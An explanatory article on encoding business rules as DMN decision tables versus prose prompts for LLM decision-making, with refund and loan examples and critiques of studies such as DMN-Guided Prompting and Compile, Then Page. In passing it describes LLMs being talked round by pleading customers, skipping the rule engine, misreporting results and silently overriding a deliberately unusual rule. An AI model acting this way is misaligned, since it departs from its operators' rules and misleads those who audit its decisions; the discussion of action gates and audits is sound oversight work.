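# Formal decision models and free-form prompts as ways to constrain and audit LLM decisions

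## Decision models, prompts and four ways to combine them

A decision model is an explicit, machine-readable statement of how a decision depends on the facts of a case. It sets out the decision's inputs, rules and possible outcomes. Banks use decision models for loan applications, insurers for claims and shops for refunds. Software can run a decision model that is detailed enough, and a person can read it to find out why an application failed.

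A free-form prompt does a similar job using decision rules written in ordinary prose in the instructions of a large language model (LLM), such as "refund customers who return an item within a month". Organisations now let LLMs handle refunds, treatments and claims, and they must choose where to put their rules. That choice affects how often the decisions are right, whether the same case gets the same answer twice, and how much an auditor can check afterwards.

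An organisation that moves from prose to a decision model and sees better decisions may not know why they improved. The notation may be easier for an LLM to follow. Filling in the notation may have led someone to clarify the rules, which would have helped just as much in prose. Or ordinary software may now compute the answer, so the LLM can no longer get it wrong.

Decision models are much older than LLMs. In the early 1960s General Electric published TABSOL, a programming language based on decision tables, and the RAND Corporation published a similar one, DETAB-X, for business use. Canada had a national standard for decision tables by 1970. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored their rules separately from the program that applied them. Commercial business rule systems brought that separation to banks and insurers, whose staff could then change a lending rule without rewriting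 the program. Medicine has Arden Syntax, which grew out of a 1989 meeting at the Arden Homestead in New York State and became a published standard in 1992. An Arden module holds the logic for a single clinical decision, such as whether to alert a doctor to a laboratory result, and puts its references to the hospital's database inside curly braces. Those references differ between hospitals, so a hospital that adopts another's module has to rewrite them even when the medical logic stays the same.

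### The parts of a DMN model

Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is the main standard for business decisions. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, adopted version 1.0 in September 2015 and version 1.6, the latest formal version, in September 2026 (OMG, *Decision Model and Notation*, 2026).

OMG's *Decision Model and Notation, v1.5* (DMN) defines a decision as the act of determining an output value from input values using stated logic. DMN describes decisions at two levels, and an organisation may use either level alone. The upper level, the decision requirements diagram, shows what each decision depends on. For a shop's refunds, it might contain a rectangle for the decision "Refund outcome" and two ovals for the input data "Days since purchase" and "Item opened", with an arrow from each oval to the rectangle. If the shop's records hold only dates, the modeller turns "Days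 since purchase" into a decision with the purchase date and return date as inputs. The modeller can also add business knowledge models, which are reusable pieces of logic that several decisions can call, and knowledge sources, which record the authority behind a rule, such as the shop's written returns policy. Red Hat's *Decision Model and Notation (DMN)*, the documentation for a commercial rule engine, describes a knowledge source as a reference to something in the real world. Software does not execute it, but an auditor can use it to trace a rule to the document that justifies it.

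The lower level holds the decision logic. Each decision has an expression that computes its output, most commonly a decision table, in which each row is a rule and the columns are conditions and outcomes. Cell entries are normally written in FEEL, the Friendly Enough Expression Language, which has numbers, text strings, true/false values, dates, durations, lists and ranges. In a range, a square bracket includes the endpoint and a round bracket excludes it, so `(14..30]` means more than 14 and no more than 30. Subtracting one date from another gives a duration, so `date("2026-03-21") - date("2026-03-01")` gives `duration("P20D")`, or 20 days.

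FEEL has a smaller version, S-FEEL, limited to simple values, comparisons, ranges and arithmetic. The difference matters if business staff are to check the rules themselves. Domain experts can generally read S-FEEL tables, according to *Tackling the DM Challenges with cDMN* (2021), a paper on an extension of DMN. *Semantic DMN* (2018), which gives DMN a logical foundation, describes full FEEL as a complex textual language unsuited to those experts. The readability claimed for DMN therefore applies mostly to plain tables, and a model full of functions and list filters is closer to program code.

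### A refund rule in full

Take a shop with the following policy. Up to and including day 14 after purchase, the customer gets a full refund. After day 14 and up to day 30, the customer gets a full refund if the item is unopened and store credit if it is opened. After day 30 the shop refuses. As a decision table, the policy needs four rules:

| U | Days since purchase | Item opened | Refund outcome |
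|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[0..14]` | `-` | "full refund" |
| 2 | `(14..30]` | `false` | "full refund" |
| 3 | `(14..30]` | `true` | "store credit" |
| 4 | `> 30` | `-` | "refusal" |

A dash means the input is irrelevant to that rule. The letter U in the corner is the hit policy, which determines what the table returns when several rows match.

Now a customer returns an opened item on day 20. Rule 1 fails because 20 is outside 0 to 14. Rule 2 passes its first test because 20 is more than 14 and no more than 30, but fails its second because the item must be unopened. Rule 4 fails because 20 is not more than 30. Only Rule 3 passes both tests, so the table returns "store credit". Other software has to issue the credit, because OMG requires decision logic to be free of side effects.

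This table can be checked without running any cases. The day column has three bands and the opened column has two values, which makes six combinations. Rules 1 and 4 cover two each and rules 2 and 3 cover one each, so the four rules cover every combination exactly once. OMG calls a table complete when its rules cover every combination of the expected input values.

If nobody recorded whether the item was opened, a return on day 10 still gets a full refund, because rule 1 ignores that column. A return on day 20 matches neither rule 2 nor rule 3, so the result is null, FEEL's marker for an absent value. Whoever writes the table can handle this by setting a default output or adding an outcome such as "refer to staff".

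DMN tools store and exchange models as XML, a text format with labelled tags. Rule 3 looks roughly like this in the file:

```xml
<rule>
  <inputEntry><text>(14..30]</text></inputEntry>
  <inputEntry><text>true</text></inputEntry>
  <outputEntry><text>"store credit"</text></outputEntry>
</rule>
```

The column names appear once, further up in the file, and a reader of the XML has to match them to the entries by position.

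### When several rules match

If the author had mistyped the opening bracket in rules 2 and 3, writing `[14..30]`, day 14 would match rule 1 and one of those two rules, and the result would depend on the hit policy.

OMG's default policy, Unique, forbids overlapping rules, and Red Hat's engine raises an error when two rules match, which exposes the mistake. Any allows rules to overlap as long as the matching rules have the same output. An unopened item on day 14 matches rules 1 and 2, which both give a full refund, so the table works. An opened item matches rules 1 and 3, which disagree; OMG leaves the result undefined, and Red Hat's engine again raises an error. First applies the topmost matching rule. The opened item gets a full refund, which happens to be right, and the mistake goes unnoticed. Collect returns a list containing both "full refund" and "store credit", which is useless for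 deciding a refund.

Camunda's *Choosing the DMN hit policy*, guidance from another maker of decision software, uses the Collect hit policy to find every department that may review an order. With a plus sign added, Collect sums the outputs of the matching rules to produce a score. In Camunda's credit example, a customer gets −15 points for a bad history, then 5 and 10 points from two separate rules for a good income, for a total of 0.

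First is popular because it makes tables short. The refund policy could have day entries of `<= 14`, `<= 30`, `<= 30` and a dash, with only the second rule requiring an unopened item. The third rule would read "up to day 30, store credit", which is true only for customers who match neither of the first two rules. Swapping the second and third rules would make every customer with an unopened item lose the refund after day 14. OMG says that First tables are hard to validate by hand and does not consider them good practice. Camunda recommends First for clear-cut exclusions, such as a rule at the top that rejects anyone on a blocklist, but also warns that First tables are more error-prone than they look.

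DMN also has the Priority, Output order and Rule order policies, which rank or sort the matches. Not every engine implements all of them (Camunda's lacks Priority and Output order). A single letter in the corner of the table shows which policy applies, and someone who overlooks the letter can get a different answer from the same rows.

### When a model becomes executable

A table can follow the DMN standard without being executable. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation 1.2* defines three conformance levels for software. Level 1 covers diagrams and tables whose cells may contain any text, including natural language, and software at this level "is never required to interpret expressions". Level 2 software must also interpret S-FEEL, which makes models executable, and Level 3 software must interpret full FEEL.

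A Level 1 DMN decision table can contain "recent" in the day column and "reasonable condition" in the next, which makes it no more precise than a paragraph that uses the same words. OMG points out that even at Level 2, full automation needs logic that gives a result for every possible set of input values. Partial automation is more common, with a rule that sends some cases to a person.

### What "within a month" leaves open

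Most prompts state the shop's policy loosely, in a sentence like "Customers can return items within a month for a refund, but opened items may only qualify for store credit." Its author would have to settle several questions to turn that sentence into the table above.

- How long is a month? A calendar month runs from 28 to 31 days, and the table needs one number.
- Does the last day count? The author has to choose between a square bracket and a round one.
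- When does the count start? It could be purchase, dispatch or delivery, and the column needs a name.
- Does an opened item get store credit from the first day? The 14-day band has vanished from the prose.
- What does "may" mean? An outcome cell holds one outcome. If staff have discretion, the table needs a "refer to staff" outcome and a rule that leads to it.
- What happens after a month? The sentence implies a refusal without stating one.

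The loose sentence permits either a full refund or store credit for the customer on day 20, so an LLM could give one answer on Monday and the other on Tuesday without breaking any rule it was given.

Some questions remain after the policy is written as a table. The column "Item opened" accepts true or false, but the table doesn't define "opened". If a customer cut the tape on the outer box but left the inner seal intact, whoever fills in the value decides whether the item was opened. The table also has no column for faulty goods, so a broken item returned on day 31 is refused like any other late return, though the shop may never have meant the policy to cover it.

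The exact policy at the start of the refund example answers all the questions on the list in plain English, without a table. The table's advantage is that an omission shows up as a blank cell or a missing range, while a paragraph with a gap in it still reads smoothly. A trial that compares the loose sentence with the table therefore tests clearer content and formal notation at once. Separating their effects requires an information-matched comparison, in which both prompts contain the same rules and differ only in form.

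### Output schemas and trained classifiers

Developers often attach an output schema to an LLM. A schema fixes the shape of an answer but contains no rules for choosing one, so it is not a decision model, though it is easily mistaken for one. It might require a field named "outcome" that contains only "full refund", "store credit" or "refusal". This keeps the LLM from inventing a 60% refund that the shop does not offer. But if the LLM answers "full refund" for the opened item on day 20, the answer satisfies the schema and is still wrong. In DMN terms, a schema corresponds to the optional list of allowed values at the head of the outcome column, without any of the table's rules.

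In machine learning, "decision model" can also mean a classifier, a program whose parameters have been fitted to past cases. A classifier's training data can look just like a decision table. A well-known teaching example lists the weather on fourteen days and whether someone played golf on each. Each row records what happened on one day, whereas a row in a decision table specifies what should happen in every case that matches it. A shop could train a classifier on its past refunds, and it would reproduce the staff's habits, including those that broke the policy.

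DMN lets a decision call an analytic model as a function. For example, a refund table could have an extra column for a trained classifier's fraud score and a rule that refers high scores to staff. An auditor could then see which score triggered the referral, but would have to look outside the table to learn how the classifier produced it.

### The four arrangements

An LLM and a set of rules can share the work of a decision in four basic ways.

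| Arrangement | What reads the case | What applies the rules | Form of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form prompt | LLM | LLM | Prose in the instructions |
| Specification in the prompt | LLM | LLM | Formal specification, as text in the instructions |
| Engine execution | LLM, which extracts the inputs | Rule engine | Specification that the engine runs |
| Action gate | LLM | LLM, then a software check on the action it proposes | Instructions for the LLM, formal rules for the gate |

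A refund request illustrates how each would work. A customer writes that she bought headphones "about three weeks ago", opened the box and found that they hurt her ears. She would like her money back. The order record shows she bought them 20 days ago.

With a free-form prompt, the LLM reads her message and the policy and writes a decision, all in one stretch of text generation. Any errors also occur within that generation. The LLM may overlook that she opened the box, interpret "a month" differently than the shop intended, forget a rule from the middle of a long prompt, or give in to a customer who pleads well. If it adds an explanation, that is a self-reported rationale, which may not describe how it reached its decision.

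A specification in the prompt replaces prose instructions with a decision table or another formal text, as in *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025). This can remove much of the ambiguity in the wording. However, the LLM still makes the whole decision, and no software enforces the brackets or the hit policy, so the LLM can pick rule 2 where rule 3 applies.

Engine execution takes that step away from the LLM. The LLM performs input extraction, turning the message into typed values (days since purchase = 20, item opened = true). A rule engine evaluates the table and returns "store credit", and the LLM words the reply. The engine will return the same outcome every time for the same values, but errors can still occur before and after it runs. If the LLM records "opened" as false, the engine returns a full refund and correctly records the rule that matched. The shop can reduce this risk by taking the number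 of days from the order record, but it may have only the customer's word for whether the box was opened. The LLM may also describe the result wrongly or answer the customer without calling the engine. A mistake in the table itself will affect every customer it applies to.

An action gate lets the LLM decide but checks the decision before it takes effect. Suppose the LLM proposes paying a full refund. The gate looks up the purchase date, evaluates the rules for an opened item on day 20 and blocks the payment. The LLM can then propose store credit instead. This protects the shop's money even if the LLM has misread the policy or been manipulated by a customer. However, if the gate relies on the LLM to determine whether the item was opened and the LLM gets this wrong, the gate will apply the rules to the wrong facts.

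A gate that checks payment requests also misses errors made without one. If the LLM wrongly turns away a customer on day 5, it proposes no payment, so there is no request for the gate to check. If it promises a full refund in the chat, the customer sees that as a commitment by the shop before any payment request exists. A gate can catch these errors only if the shop treats refusals and promises as actions too, and sends them through the same check before the customer sees them.

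## Giving the model a DMN file to read

Putting the specification in the prompt needs the least new software of the four arrangements. An organisation that already keeps its rules in DMN can paste the file into the LLM's instructions and ask for a decision. Shaghayegh Abedi and Amin Jalali developed this idea into a method in *DMN-Guided Prompting* and tried it on student coursework at Stockholm University. Accuracy was much higher with DMN, but the study does not show how much of the difference came from the notation.

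### How the prompt works

The method divides a decision model into triples. Each triple has a set of inputs, a decision table that picks an outcome, and a literal expression, which here holds the message for each outcome. The running example is a bank loan with two inputs, salary and credit score, and this table:

| U | Salary (string) | Credit score (string) | Eligible for loan? (string) |
|---|---|---|---|
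| 1 | `> 50000` | `>= 700` | approve |
| 2 | `> 50000` | `[650..700[` | manual_review |
| 3 | `-` | `-` | decline |

"String" means text. The outward-facing bracket after 700 excludes that number, just as a round bracket would.

The prompt has four parts. Part A contains the DMN file, in XML, and a plain-language description of the case. Part B tells the LLM to find each decision in the file and rewrite it as a dictionary entry that lists the rule's name, inputs, table and messages. Part C tells the LLM to apply each entry to the case, and Part D asks for only the resulting messages.

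Part C contains the decision itself. Suppose an applicant writes that she earns 60,000 a year and has a credit score of 680.

1. The LLM reads the names of the inputs from the dictionary and looks for their values in her text. It finds a salary of 60,000 and a score of 680.
2. It compares those values with the table. The score lies between 650 and 700, so row 2 gives "manual_review".
3. It looks up the message for that outcome.
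4. It returns the message word for word, telling her that the application needs a manual review.

The second step includes examples of how to read a range. *Integrating DMN and LLM for Automated Student Feedback and Support* (Abedi, 2025), a master's thesis on the same project, prints them in full. They cover five combinations of brackets and end with a warning that 39 must not match `[40..50]`. Abedi and Jalali describe the examples as crucial for avoiding errors at boundaries, which suggests that the LLMs did not apply DMN's brackets reliably without them.

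The method makes the rules easier to maintain, because an instructor or loan officer can change a threshold in a table editor without editing the prompt. The fixed messages also make the LLM less likely to improvise wording.

However, the LLM carries out every step itself. It still has to handle raw XML, because it does the conversion in Part B and each dictionary entry contains a piece of XML, although Abedi presents Part B as a way to spare it from this. Ordinary software could do the conversion without error. The prompt also tells the LLM to leave the dictionary and other intermediate results out of its answer, because they made the output harder to use. Someone who receives a wrong message therefore cannot see whether the LLM misread the case or chose the wrong row. There is also no evidence that the LLM followed the four steps.

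### The course study

The coursework came from a graduate class on redesigning business processes. Groups of about six students drew Petri nets, a formal kind of process diagram, and software turned each diagram into a structured English description. Each of the nine decision tables covered one redesign principle, such as rejecting cases early after a credit check or running two tasks in parallel. For each principle, the LLM judged whether the group had applied it correctly and returned the matching message. An instructor then marked each message right or wrong.

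Abedi and Jalali ran the method on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared it with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks an LLM to reason in steps before answering. On GPT-4o, accuracy was 0.87 with the DMN prompt and 0.54 with chain of thought. On Gemini, the figures were 0.65 and 0.52.

They also reported precision, the share of the LLM's "correct" verdicts that were right, and recall, the share of correctly applied principles that the LLM recognised. For GPT-4o, they give a precision of 0.91 with DMN and 0.36 with chain of thought, and a recall of 0.90 with DMN and 1.00 with chain of thought. Abedi's October 2025 thesis repeats all these figures.

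Some of the published figures cannot be right. The paper gives labels for 14 groups and nine principles, or 126 judgments. The students had applied the principle correctly in 91 of these and incorrectly in 35. A recall of 1.00 would mean that the chain-of-thought prompt accepted all 91 correct applications. Even if it had also accepted all 35 incorrect ones, its precision would be 91/126, or 0.72, twice the published figure.

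Swapping precision and recall removes the contradiction. With a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.36, the chain-of-thought prompt accepted 33 correct pieces of work and rejected all 35 faulty ones. That gives 68 right verdicts out of 126, which matches the published accuracy of 0.54. The same swap makes both Gemini rows fit the labels, so precision and recall are almost certainly reversed in three of the four rows. The last two columns of the table below show the resulting counts.

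| Prompt and model | Accuracy | Published precision | Published recall | Correct work accepted (of 91) | Faulty work caught (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMN, GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 82 | 27 |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 33 | 35 |
| DMN, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 55 | 27 |
| Chain of thought, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 50 | 15 |

The accuracy figures hold up, but the DMN prompt's effect looks different from how Abedi describes it. Abedi treats higher precision as one of the study's clearest results, but on GPT-4o precision fell from 1.00 to 0.91. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o was far too strict and rejected 58 pieces of correct work. With the DMN prompt, it accepted 49 more of them but missed eight faults that it had caught with the other prompt. Four of those eight came from a single group, whose work it approved on all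 nine principles. On Gemini, the gain came mainly from catching more faults.

A grader could also score well on these labels without reading the coursework. Approving everything would score 0.72, better than three of the four combinations. Giving every group the same nine verdicts, based on which principles the class usually got right, would score 0.82. Choosing those verdicts requires hindsight, but GPT-4o with DMN matched the labels on only six more judgments than this method would.

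### What could explain the gain

Abedi and Jalali chose the chain-of-thought baseline to isolate the effect of the DMN structure, and they call the two sets of prompts equivalent. Neither the paper nor the thesis prints the baseline prompt, so readers cannot tell whether it contained the same rules in the same detail, the examples of ranges, the instruction to take one rule at a time, or the fixed messages, all of which can go into a prose prompt.

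The range examples probably mattered little in the course, because its principles concern the arrangement of tasks more than numbers. Taking the rules one at a time is a more plausible cause, since judging nine short rules separately is easier for an LLM than assessing a whole assignment at once, whatever notation the rules are in. The study cannot separate these effects because it has only one baseline.

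Detailed rules can make a large difference by themselves. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) asked LLMs to choose the clinical guideline scenario that fitted each patient. Adding the guideline's entry rules to the prompt raised exact agreement from 38.3% to 59.5%. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples gave no consistent further gain. If the chain-of-thought prompt in the course study lacked some of the detail in the DMN tables, that could explain much of the gap.

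The paper reports 24 participating groups but gives results for only 14, and doesn't explain what happened to the other ten. Instructors both wrote the rules and judged the output, and the paper mentions no second marker. All the judgments come from one course, where the LLM received tidy descriptions produced by software, which are easier to read than customers' emails.

Even with tidy input, some errors came from reading the case. GPT-4o misjudged two groups on the principle of combining tasks because the students had used labels such as "check and register result" where the rule required a mention of credit. A more precise table would not have prevented this failure of input extraction. Abedi suggests adding a list of synonyms to convert such labels to standard terms before the LLM applies the table.

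The thesis also claims a gain in consistency, which the study did not measure. Abedi set the temperature, which controls the randomness of an LLM's output, to zero and expected identical inputs to produce identical outputs, but commercial LLMs can vary even at that setting. Neither document reports running the same input more than once. Testing consistency would mean submitting the same coursework several times and counting how often the verdict changed.

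Students rated the feedback as useful, with a median above 5.5 on a seven-point scale. They saw it only after an instructor had checked it, so the rating reflects the instructor's work as well as the LLM's.

Both LLMs date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on 2026 models. A current model might do much better than GPT-4o with either prompt. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether LLMs could predict the output of short programs, which, like applying a decision table, means following conditions to an outcome. Accuracy generally fell as a program's path passed through more decisions, with a significant drop by the third, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline. If current models also make fewer errors with decision tables, the gap between the prompts could shrink, because there would be fewer errors for DMN to prevent.

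A replication could borrow its design from *tok* (2026), which compares XML with a compact text notation for process models. Four LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, write a model of each process in both notations, under three sets of conditions. The analysis compares the notations within each LLM, text by text, and gives a margin of error for each difference. The LLMs write models rather than apply decision rules, so the experiment cannot replace a new test of DMN-guided prompting.

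### The loan table under strict rules

The loan table looks precise, but it has faults that a reader can easily miss. Take an applicant with a salary of 60,000 and a credit score of 720, and assume for now that the software treats both values as numbers. *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes* (2025) treats each cell as a test that is either true or false, which gives these results:

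| Row | Salary test | Credit score test | Does the row match? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | yes | approve |
| 2 | true | false | no | |
| 3 | true | true | yes | decline |

Two rows match this applicant and give different results. Under Unique, the table has no valid answer, and Red Hat's engine would raise an error. Under First, the bank would approve the loan.

Abedi and Jalali explain the table as if its hit policy were First, with the rows checked from top to bottom and the last row applying when none of the others do. They present this as how decision tables work in general, but in DMN a catch-all last row works that way only under First.

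The overlap affects every applicant who qualifies for approval or manual review, because row 3 matches everyone. Those applicants match two rows, which Unique does not allow, so the table can only return "decline".

A second problem is that both inputs are strings, but the cells compare them with numbers. In FEEL, comparing the text "60000" with the number 50000 gives null, which does not count as true. Rows 1 and 2 then fail for every applicant, and only row 3 matches. An engine that follows FEEL strictly would decline the applicant with a score of 720 under either hit policy, without reporting anything unusual. Other engines might convert the text to a number or stop with an error.

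The messages also have faults. The message for the outcome "approve" is named "approave_message", so software looking for an exact match would not find it. The literal expression also uses equals signs to attach names to messages, but in FEEL an equals sign tests whether two values are equal.

An LLM would most likely approve the loan anyway. Part C of the prompt does not mention hit policies or explain what to do when two rows match. The DMN file may not mention the policy either, since Unique is the default and can be left out. The applicant clears both thresholds and the bottom row is a catch-all, so the author's intention is easy to guess.

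The bank wanted an approval, but the LLM reached it by guessing the author's intention, not by applying the rules of DMN. A notation has exact semantics only if something enforces them, and nothing does here. The same file can therefore produce an approval, a refusal or an error, depending on what reads it. A different LLM might interpret the prompt's instruction to evaluate values "strictly" literally and choose another answer.

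Because the LLM repairs the table silently, the bank has no reason to correct it. The bank may discover the faults only when it moves the file to an engine and its best applicants start to trigger errors. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine LLMs with rules, recommends checking a drafted decision table for structural anomalies before anyone adopts it. Such a check would catch the overlap.

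The bank could correct the table by changing the input types to numbers and the hit policy to First. It could also keep Unique and replace row 3 with two rows that do not overlap with the others:

| U | Salary (number) | Credit score (number) | Eligible for loan? (string) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `> 50000` | `>= 700` | "approve" |
| 2 | `> 50000` | `[650..700)` | "manual_review" |
| 3 | `> 50000` | `< 650` | "decline" |
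| 4 | `<= 50000` | `-` | "decline" |

Silent repair is more dangerous when a table is unusual on purpose. Suppose the bank sends every applicant with a score above 800 to manual review because it has found that fraudsters often present perfect credit histories. An LLM that fills in what the author probably meant could take that row for a mistake.

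## Whether form matters when the content is the same

The DMN course study could not separate the effect of the notation from the effect of more complete rules. Most comparisons of prose with formal rules have the same weakness, because whoever writes the decision table also fills in what the prose left unspecified.

Four versions of the shop's refund policy would separate the two:

| | Prose | Table |
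|---|---|---|
| Loose content | "Customers can return items within a month..." | A table with "recent" in the day column |
| Exact content | The full policy in plain English, with its 14-day and 30-day limits | The four-rule table with `[0..14]` and `(14..30]` |

A typical trial compares loose prose with an exact table, which changes both content and form. Comparing prose with a table that has the same content measures the effect of form, while comparing loose and exact content in the same form measures the effect of clearer content. Testing all four combinations also shows whether the effect of form depends on how exact the content is, since a table might help only when the content is loose.

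Keeping the content equal takes care, because someone converting a policy can drop an exception or resolve an ambiguity without saying so. One safeguard is to generate both versions from a single source. Another is to work out the answer to every boundary case from each version and check that the answers agree. Both versions should also get the same amount of tuning. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for corporate review rules but does not run it. The prose version in that test must keep every threshold, priority and exception.

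### Bank procedures as prose and as a program

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) tested all four combinations of content and form. Its tasks come from *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that must follow standard operating procedures (SOPs). The benchmark simulates seven customer-service domains, with 167 tools for the agent to call and more than 900 test cases.

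Each service in the benchmark has conditions that the agent must check before acting. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the benchmark, describes four basic patterns: a single condition, several that must all hold, several of which at least one must hold, and a sequence to check in order. To book a driving test, for example, a customer must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. To prove their identity, they can give either a password or a social security number. The test cases vary which conditions hold, so the agent should carry out some requests and refuse others.

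SOPBench has two versions of every rule, one in English for the agent and one in code for the grader. An agent passes a task only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the state that the code version would produce, and makes the required checks before acting. The last requirement stops an agent from passing on a lucky guess.

The benchmark stores its rules as trees of conditions and generates the official English text from them. Yu and colleagues wrote a compiler that turns the same trees into pseudo-code, which looks like a computer program but is meant for a reader. The compiler uses no LLM and produces all 830 programs in about a tenth of a second. For a credit card application, the program runs roughly as follows:

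1. Collect the customer's username, assets and income, and ask for anything missing.
2. Call the subroutine that checks whether the username exists.
3. If it does not exist, refuse and cite the evidence.
4. If it does, submit the application.
5. Report the outcome.

The subroutine states the condition, names the tools that can check it, and requires an excerpt from the tool's output as evidence.

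The program contains more than the official text. The compiler adds instructions for checking each condition, moves login steps ahead of the checks that need them, and requires evidence for each verdict. It also keeps details that the official text omits, such as the order in which to try alternatives. Replacing the official text with the program therefore changes both content and form, and Yu and colleagues needed further experiments to separate their effects. The program is written in procedural pseudo-code rather than DMN, so the results apply to decision tables only by analogy.

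The main experiment had three arms. In the first, the LLM read the official text. In the second, it read the compiled program, which served as a specification in the prompt. In the third, software showed the LLM the program one function at a time and kept track of its place, a method Yu and colleagues call paging. The LLM still judged every condition and could take any action, so paging is neither engine execution nor an action gate.

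Six LLMs attempted 125 bank tasks, with these pass rates:

| Model | Official text | Compiled text | Compiled program, paged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

DeepSeek's gain came almost entirely from refusals. Of the 86 requests it should have refused, it handled 68.6% correctly with the official text, 93.0% with the compiled text and 100% with paging. It completed about the same number of the 39 requests it should have carried out in each case (29, 28 and 30, respectively).

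Compiled text produced significant gains for only two of the six models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, and both had done badly with the official text. Qwen3.7-Plus passed nine tasks that it had failed with the official text but failed nine that it had passed, so its overall accuracy did not change. Some of these changes may be chance, because the main comparison uses one run per task. Even so, two prompts with equal average accuracy can treat individual customers differently.

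Before the comparison, Yu and colleagues removed nine tasks because agents had rarely or never completed the goals of those tasks in earlier runs. They later confirmed faults in the simulator for two of the three goals involved. Counting all nine as failures lowers DeepSeek's scores to 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%, in the same order. The tasks cover at most 14 customer goals, and tasks with the same goal share most of their rules, so the experiment provides less independent evidence than the count of 125 tasks suggests.

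### Separating content from format

To separate the two changes, Yu and colleagues wrote the official content as code and the compiled content as prose. They tested these versions on DeepSeek and on Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model:

| Content and format | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Official content, prose | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| Official content, code | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Compiled content, prose | 88.0% | 68.0% |
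| Compiled content, code | 86.4% | 68.8% |

For DeepSeek, putting the official content into code added 14.4 points, and putting the compiled content into prose added 17.6. Combining compiled content with code gave no further gain, and the highest of the four scores came from compiled content in prose. A bank using this model could have had the whole gain without formal notation, as long as its prose contained everything in the program.

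Code may have helped with the official content because it shows how conditions fit together. Yu and colleagues kept each condition word for word and checked this with software, but the words that join the conditions changed. For example, "an account and a password or a security number" can be read in two ways, and indented code shows which one is meant. Part of the measured format effect may therefore come from clearer content. That would also explain why code added nothing once the prose spelled out the same structure.

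For Qwen2.5-7B, code lowered the score on the official content by 12.8 points, and compiled content in prose raised it by 2.4, too little to distinguish from chance. But the code version also put Chinese headings and connecting phrases around the English conditions. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test entirely in English, the loss shrank to 5.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The Chinese cannot explain the whole drop, since the compiled program also used it and scored 68.8%. It is still unclear whether code by itself harms weak models.

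The compiled content might have helped only because it named the right tool for each check. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding all the checking instructions to the end of the official text. DeepSeek's score rose from 70.4% to 76.8%, not a significant gain, and both compiled versions still scored significantly higher, the code version by 9.6 points and the prose version by 11.2. The arrangement seems to account for much of the difference. The compiled versions put each condition next to the tool that checks it and the step that depends on it, which a writer can also do in prose.

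The compiler also writes a separate program for each task, based on what the customer wants. For DeepSeek, this cut the typical system message from 16,299 characters to 9,941, and the shorter prompt may have helped. A real bank would have to work out what the customer wanted before it could choose the right program. It would also need its rules in machine-readable form, which SOPBench supplied. The experiment does not test how many errors people make when they convert a written policy by hand.

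### Why paging harmed the weaker models

With paging, the LLM is shown about 570 characters of the program at a time. It uses a tool to report when it enters a function, finishes it or chooses a branch. Across all seven domains, DeepSeek passed 58 tasks with paging that it failed with the full compiled text, and failed 19 that it passed with the full text. Qwen3.7-Plus gained 75 and lost 31. Qwen2.5-7B, tested on six domains, gained 59 and lost 237.

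Having to work from the current function seems to have caused the drop in performance. The reporting alone does not explain it, because none of the three models tested did significantly worse when they had to make the same reports with the whole program in view. Hiding the rest of the program does not explain it either. When Yu and colleagues put the current function first and the complete program below it, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2% on the bank tasks, almost the same as with paging.

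GPT-4o-mini often kept making checks after completing the customer's request. In 19 of its 64 failures with paging, the result was right but the sequence of actions was wrong. Counting these 19 as passes would raise its score to 64.0%, still 11.2 points below its score with the full compiled text. Both weak models could identify their place in the procedure when asked directly, but did not reliably use that information otherwise.

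For DeepSeek, most of the benefit came from putting the current function first. Across the seven domains, it passed 88.2% of tasks with the full compiled text, 91.0% with the current function placed above the full program, and 92.9% with everything else hidden. On the bank tasks, paging nearly doubled the average amount of text DeepSeek had to process, from about 86,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task to 169,000. But it also leaves a log of each step, which is useful to an auditor even where accuracy does not improve.

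### Prose against JSON

JSON is a text format that stores information in named fields and lists. Two studies from August 2026 gave LLMs the same instructions as prose and as JSON. One reports that prose worked clearly better, and the other found no detectable difference in correctness.

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) built a filter for messages that programmers send to AI coding assistants. An LLM reads each message and decides whether it contains passwords, confidential material or other things that a 106-line policy prohibits. On 927 test messages, the filter's accuracy was 96.8% when the policy was written in prose and 90.7% when it was written in JSON.

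Park and colleagues describe the two versions as having identical content, but they print only the prose. They had improved the prose policy by testing it on other messages and adding rules and examples where it failed, but they describe no such tuning for the JSON version. The prose is also highly structured, with headings, a list of categories, and lines that each begin with a decision such as "BLOCK when". The study therefore compares organised English with JSON and has little bearing on ordinary paragraphs.

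The published accuracy for JSON also conflicts with the published error rates. The test set had 368 messages that the filter should have stopped and 559 that it should have let through, which gives these counts:

| Policy format | Sensitive messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Accuracy from these counts | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 13 | 17 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| JSON | 27 | 7 | 96.3% | 90.7% |

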